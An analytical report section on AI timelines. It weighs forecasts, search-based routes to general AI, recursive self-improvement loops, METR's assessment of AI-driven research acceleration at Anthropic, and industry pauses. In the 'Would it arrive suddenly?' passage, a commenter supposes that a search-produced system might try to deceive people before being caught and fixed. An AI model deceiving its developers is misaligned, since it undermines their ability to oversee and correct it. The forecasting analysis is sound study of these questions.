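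Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

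Several methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do gives late 2027, and doing the same with reported labour speedups gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. But these methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

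Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public can't check it. METR also notes that its main index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is harder to see in public models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at those models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace.

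He accepts that progress is accelerating but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also called for much more and better evidence.

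### Panels, platforms and what each forecast includes

Expert panels give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Together, the experts' two answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

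In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. The robotics requirement could delay the date even if AI could already do all office work. Both sets of forecasts predate METR's investigation at Anthropic.

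| Forecast | What people extrapolate | What counts as arrival | Date | Does automated search enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Affordable effective computation | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 in 2020; 2040 in 2022 | Yes, in two anchors and in algorithmic progress |
| Time horizons | Length of tasks AI can complete | No agreed level | Mid-2028 for a working year, at the current pace | Only through its effect on the models tested |
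| Capabilities Index | Combined benchmark scores | No agreed level | None | Only through its effect on the models tested |
| AI Futures Project | AI's effect on the speed of research | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Yes, as part of automated research |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts' judgement | AI better than strong professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Only if panellists consider it |
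| Metaculus | Forecasters' judgement | One system that passes four kinds of test | October 2032 | Only if forecasters consider it |

The different definitions explain only some of the spread. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both describe AI that outperforms professionals across most intellectual work, yet their dates are more than twenty years apart. They disagree mainly about whether recent progress will continue or accelerate, and whether it will carry over to work that is hard to measure.

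### Counting the same discoveries twice

A trend includes improvements from any source. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency includes small contributions from automated search, such as the Swish activation function. AlphaEvolve's faster code for training Gemini reduced training time without reducing the number of operations, so it counts toward a different trend, the growth in computation per dollar.

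If search supplied a tenth (an invented figure) of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would have grown 2.7-fold a year without it instead of threefold. A forecaster who extrapolates the threefold trend already assumes that search will keep contributing at that rate. Adding extra growth for search would count its contribution twice.

The mistake is much larger in a model of automated research. Suppose general AI is four years away at the old pace of progress, but AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If that speedup stays constant, the wait falls to 2.4 years. Someone who reads about Recursive's system and then applies another factor of 1.7 for search gets 1.4 years. But language-model-guided search is one of the ways AI speeds up research, so no evidence supports subtracting the extra year.

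It is unclear how much of the current speedup comes from such search. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that fully autonomous work contributed less. The share from search could grow, in which case extrapolating past efficiency gains would underestimate future ones. The AI Futures model is meant to include that growth, so adding it to the model's forecast would count it twice.

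Forecasters could justify moving their dates further if search could succeed without these trends. If a successor to POET could produce general AI from simulated worlds alone, it would not depend on better language models, and forecasters could treat it as a separate competitor to scaling. They could also justify a shift if search produced an advance well ahead of the trend. For example, a new learning rule that cut the computation for frontier training tenfold would deliver about two years of normal efficiency gains at once. Recursive's speedrun record was worth about a month of progress at the contest's recent pace, so it gives little reason to move a date that already assumes continued progress.

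### Why AI-GAs lack a trend line

None of these forecasts has a trend line for AI-GAs, which would require a measure of progress that stays the same as the search grows. Language models have several such measures, including perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to compare models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining and depends on how each company divides up its text. But researchers can at least compare the perplexity of a small model with that of a large one.

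An open-ended search changes its own tests as it runs. The number of new, solvable obstacle courses showed that Enhanced POET was still producing challenges, but such a count doesn't measure progress towards general AI, because 100 obstacle courses don't represent the same progress as 100 programming problems. Researchers could use a fixed set of outside tests instead, but these may miss abilities that become useful only later.

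Scaling laws also need many runs. For language models, researchers train the same kind of network with different amounts of computation and fit a formula such as

error = a × computation^(−b) + c,

where a and b describe how the error falls and c is the level it approaches. They can then predict the result of a larger run before paying for it. The original POET experiment had three runs, all at about the same scale. DiscoRL's rule improved as its designers added environments, and DeepMind's agents adapted better with a larger set of tasks, but those results describe particular systems and don't predict how much search would lead to general AI.

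A 2025 paper on automated architecture search, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, claimed to provide a scaling law for scientific discovery. Its system ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU hours and found 106 architectures that the researchers classed as state of the art among designs of one type. The number of discoveries rose roughly linearly with computation, so each experiment had about the same chance of success throughout the run. This trend doesn't show that the designs kept getting better, or that the best of them would still outperform others in a large model.

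Other recent measurements are closely related but don't measure an AI-GA. Anthropic's figures track how much research its models can do, and the speedrun tracks how quickly people and AI agents together can train one small model. A more useful experiment would run the same search several times at each of several budgets, say 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and test the resulting learners on tasks not used in the search. Even then, a forecaster would have to extrapolate the trend in scores across many orders of magnitude of compute and decide which score counted as general AI.

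## How far would a working search-based route move the date?

A forecaster can estimate how far a working AI-GA would move the date of general AI without being able to predict when one will arrive. The estimate depends mainly on whether search competes with scaling or speeds it up.

### Search as a separate route

Suppose scaling has an 8% chance of producing general AI in each year that general AI hasn't yet arrived. (The yearly chances in these examples are invented.) The chance of still waiting after t years is 0.92^t, which falls to one half after 8.3 years. Now add a search-based route with an independent 3% chance each year. General AI fails to arrive in a given year only if both routes fail, so the chance of still waiting becomes

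(0.92 × 0.97)^t = 0.892^t,

and the median falls to 6.1 years.

The search-based route reaches general AI before scaling does only about 27% of the time. But when it does, scaling would have taken another 12 years on average, so adding the search-based route makes the median arrival date more than two years earlier. The chance that general AI arrives within two years also rises from 15% to 20%.

The gain depends heavily on how fast scaling is:

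| Scaling's yearly chance | Median with scaling alone | Median with search at 3% | How often search is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 years | 13.7 years | 60% |
| 8% | 8.3 years | 6.1 years | 27% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 8% |

The top and bottom rows are close to real forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a roughly 40% chance by 2050, which is about 2% a year. The AI Futures Project's range for the end of 2027 implies 30% a year or more. Search would bring the median forward by two decades in the top row and by about eight weeks in the bottom row.

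The 21-year gain in the top row is probably too large, because someone who thinks general AI is so hard that scaling will take decades should usually give search a lower chance too. If search had a 0.5% chance each year instead of 3%, the gain would fall to 7 years.

Search may also take money, chips and researchers away from scaling. If that cuts scaling's yearly chance from 8% to 6%, the median is 7.5 years, and search brings it forward by less than one year instead of more than two. If scaling's chance fell below about 5.2%, funding search would delay the median.

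Both routes may also have to wait for the same computing power. In the 8% example, search shortens the median wait of 8.3 years by 27%, or 2.2 years. If developers need five of the 8.3 years to build data centres that both routes depend on, search can shorten only the other 3.3 years, and it saves 0.9 years. If it also takes resources from scaling, as before, it saves about four months. The same reasoning applies if both routes have to wait for a better language model.

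### Search as a way to speed up scaling

The most useful search systems in 2026 already contribute to scaling, so it is more realistic to treat search as a way to speed up scaling.

Suppose general AI needs six orders of magnitude more effective computation than the largest current training run, though nobody knows the true figure. If computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective computation grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and the gap closes in 6 ÷ 1.18 = 5.1 years. If search doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, each year would bring two years' worth of efficiency gains, a factor of 3² = 9. Effective computation would then grow 45-fold a year, and the gap would close in 3.6 years.

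Smaller or later contributions save less:

| What search contributes | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the trend | 5.1 |
| Algorithmic progress 10% faster | 4.9 |
| One discovery that cuts training computation tenfold | 4.3 |
| Algorithmic progress twice as fast, starting in two years | 4.2 |
| Algorithmic progress twice as fast, starting now | 3.6 |

Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress shortens the wait by less than half, because more than half of the growth comes from computation, which search leaves unchanged in this example.

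A saving of a year and a half is about the size of an ordinary forecast revision. Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he and Eli Lifland had moved their median dates for AI that matches top experts earlier by about that much in three months. The published results of search systems fall far short of a doubling. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time equals a few days of algorithmic progress.

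### When would the gains compound?

The table assumes a constant speedup. If better AI improved the search, and the search produced better AI, the speedup itself would grow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would sustain itself. They mean that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stayed fixed. This happens when

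(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

The return to research measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. In most industries it is lower, and researchers have to keep increasing their effort just to maintain steady progress.

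On Epoch's Capabilities Index, multiplying effective computation by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

The best available estimate, about 9% per point, is well below that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speedup, and 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

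Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their speedup, and research speeds up less than people's work does because it also needs computation. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts in proportion to its cost, making it four times as productive raises research effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6 times, which is 3% per point.

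But a loop that doesn't sustain itself can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, each gain in efficiency returns 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59 of the effort needed to repeat it. If the number of researchers and the amount of computation kept growing as before, the long-run rate of algorithmic progress would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or 2.4 times the rate without the loop. At 3% per point, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as without the loop. It would slow again if those outside inputs stopped growing.

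The time each round takes also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. Suppose each round makes research 20% faster, so that after seven rounds it is 3.6 times as fast. If a round means testing and adopting a new coding tool, it might take a month, and seven rounds would take seven months. If it means training a new frontier model, it might take six months, and seven rounds three and a half years. An AI-GA that had to train a long-lived learner in every round would be slower still.

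Some gains also run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. But a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. And if a kernel accounts for half of the total computation, even an infinitely fast version would only double the overall speed. Progress could therefore come in a spurt that ends when the parts AI can't improve take up most of the computation. Search has so far produced its most useful results in the areas with the least room for improvement. Architectures and learning rules have more room, but they are much harder to test.

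### Would experiments hold the loop back?

The main dispute is about computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI supplies many more ideas but companies have no more chips to test them on, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on running experiments, AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only double the project's speed.

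The reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can catch a bug before it wastes a training run, choose the test that best distinguishes between two theories, or learn more from a small model. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to measure how far labour can replace computation in this way, and it was inconclusive.

Some algorithmic advances may also help only when computation grows. Research by Hans Gundlach and others found that pretraining algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If advances do depend on scale in this way, an automated researcher with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. But the difference could also have arisen because developers were planning larger runs and had little reason to search for methods that worked best in small ones.

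A search-based route is more exposed to these limits than human research. It tests candidates usually in small models, where measured gains have been lower. If the gap in gains reflects only researchers' priorities, though, small-scale search might find good methods that people have ignored.

Data could also be a limit, and search might help more directly there. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers are only starting to learn how to build good environments for reinforcement learning. If environments are the scarce input, an advance in Clune's third pillar would speed up scaling more than another faster kernel would.

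METR looked for bottlenecks during its investigation at Anthropic and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, saw no evidence of any that would significantly hold back further progress. That is important evidence against a near-term limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes.

### What the companies have measured

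According to Anthropic's own automation index, the share of the company's model research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Both findings can be true. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people still did the other 74%, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) also notes that Anthropic hasn't said how close it is to fully autonomous improvement.

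METR later estimated that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. So progress has probably sped up, but it is much less certain that it has doubled.

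The disagreement affects Anthropic's safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe they posed was low. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.

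Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious of the circumstances, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is a good reason to want to see the redacted evidence, but it doesn't show that METR's estimate is wrong.

Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey was weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Even if the new figure is right, it may be compatible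 with a doubling, because with labour at a third of costs, a 12-fold increase in its productivity would multiply research effort by about 2.3.

OpenAI's figures are more useful for judging whether the speedup comes from search. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), its agents completed without help 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write code for running models. OpenAI also asked researchers where their most important ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited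 people with all the ideas they named.

An AI-GA would have to find such ideas itself, so most of the speedup inside these companies seems to come from AI assisting human research. That could change quickly. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in ideas for long, but others complained that agents still lacked research taste and that their work needed close checking.

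*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey, supports a similar conclusion. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It doesn't find that any system has accelerated reliably.

### Dates from the advocates

In December 2022, Clune gave a 30% chance of general AI by 2030. In March 2023 he told TalkRL that he stood by this estimate, though he might now be slightly more aggressive. By general AI he meant AI doing half of the work that people were paid for in 2023. His estimate covered any route, so we can't tell from it how likely he thought an AI-GA was.

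In July 2026 he estimated a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. That implies a chance of about 5% in each of the first two years and, if it hasn't arrived by then, about 18% in each of the next three. His 2026 essay gives no date.

Others who expect AI to automate its own development have named earlier dates. Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express, the company wants a system that can advance deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because companies also use targets to motivate staff and attract investors.

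These dates are for language models that do research, a milestone on the way to general AI or perhaps a consequence of it. None is a forecast for a search that starts from scratch. Clune gives even odds of self-improving AI by mid-2031, but the AI Futures Project, which has one of the shortest scaling-based forecasts, thinks that AI matching top experts could well arrive before 2028. If that forecast is right, scaling with help from AI will produce AI that can do research as well as people before Clune expects it.

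Forecasters without a stake in the outcome were more cautious when METR asked them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computation would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic makes those forecasts look low, but it doesn't settle the question because it is a doubling of a different measure.

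### Would it arrive suddenly?

Clune thinks an AI-GA could produce general AI suddenly. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of his paper describes a huge computation in which one lucky choice eventually produces a very powerful learning algorithm. There might be little sign beforehand that general AI was close.

In a reply under the newsletter, one commenter calls this unlikely and expects the search to keep producing better learning algorithms while people get better at adapting them to real tasks. Along the way, one of these systems might try to deceive people and fail. Developers could then fix the problem, stop using the approach, or limit themselves to less capable systems.

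A simple model shows why a search can look stalled before it jumps. If a search draws candidates independently, the chance that the nth is the best so far is 1/n. The expected number of records is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n,

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 candidates and 14 for a million. Records become rare, with long flat periods between them, and the length of a flat period says little about when the next record will come. Whether it matters depends on its size. If the best designs are only slightly better than one another, each record is a small step. If a few designs are enormously better than the rest, one draw could change everything.

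Real searches build on their earlier successes, which makes progress smoother than independent draws would. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by gaining ordinary features one after another, and Recursive's record-setting programs combined many small changes. These examples favour the gradual view, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if a search found a new kind of general learner, because neither search was designed to find one.

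The time between finding such a learner and having a capable system could also be short. If the learner needed as much experience as a person gets in 20 years, but could take it in 100 times faster than real time, it would catch up in about ten weeks. A developer might then have only weeks to test a system that had previously looked unimpressive. This speedup would work for text and simulations, but not for skills that require experiments in the physical world.

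Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a public warning either. Much of the acceleration that METR measured came from models that were unreleased at the time, and outsiders learned about them only because Anthropic had invited METR in. A company running a private search could watch its learners improve for a year before anyone else knew.

### What pauses would do to this route

In 2026, AI companies began to pause some of their own work. In August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according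 to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang disagreed.

These measures could delay search more than they delay ordinary scaling. Language-model-guided search depends on running the code the model writes, so a ban on tool use would stop it completely, but a company could still pretrain a larger model on text. Restrictions on risky environments would hold back a system that invents its own environments. An open-ended search is also hard to approve in advance, because its value lies in producing things nobody expected. Clune accepts in his essay that this creativity carries particular risks.

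If restrictions in the two-route example prevent search from starting for three years but don't affect scaling, the median rises from 6.1 years to 6.9, and the gain from search falls from 2.2 years to 1.4. A one-year pause in both routes delays both by a year.

A short pause has less effect when search only speeds up progress. In the example where search doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, a six-month suspension of search would close the gap less than two months later than without the pause, because human research and the growth of computation would continue at the old rate. OpenAI's interruptions were also short enough for it to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

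Limits on the size of training runs would have the opposite effect, because they would slow scaling but still allow searches that use small models. If such a limit cut scaling's yearly chance from 8% to 4%, the median for scaling alone would be 17 years. Adding search at 3% would shorten that to 9.7 years, a gain of more than seven years, compared with two without the limit. Smaller companies outside a voluntary agreement could also keep searching with models that anyone can download. They would no longer benefit from new frontier models, but a limit based only on computation might not apply to them.
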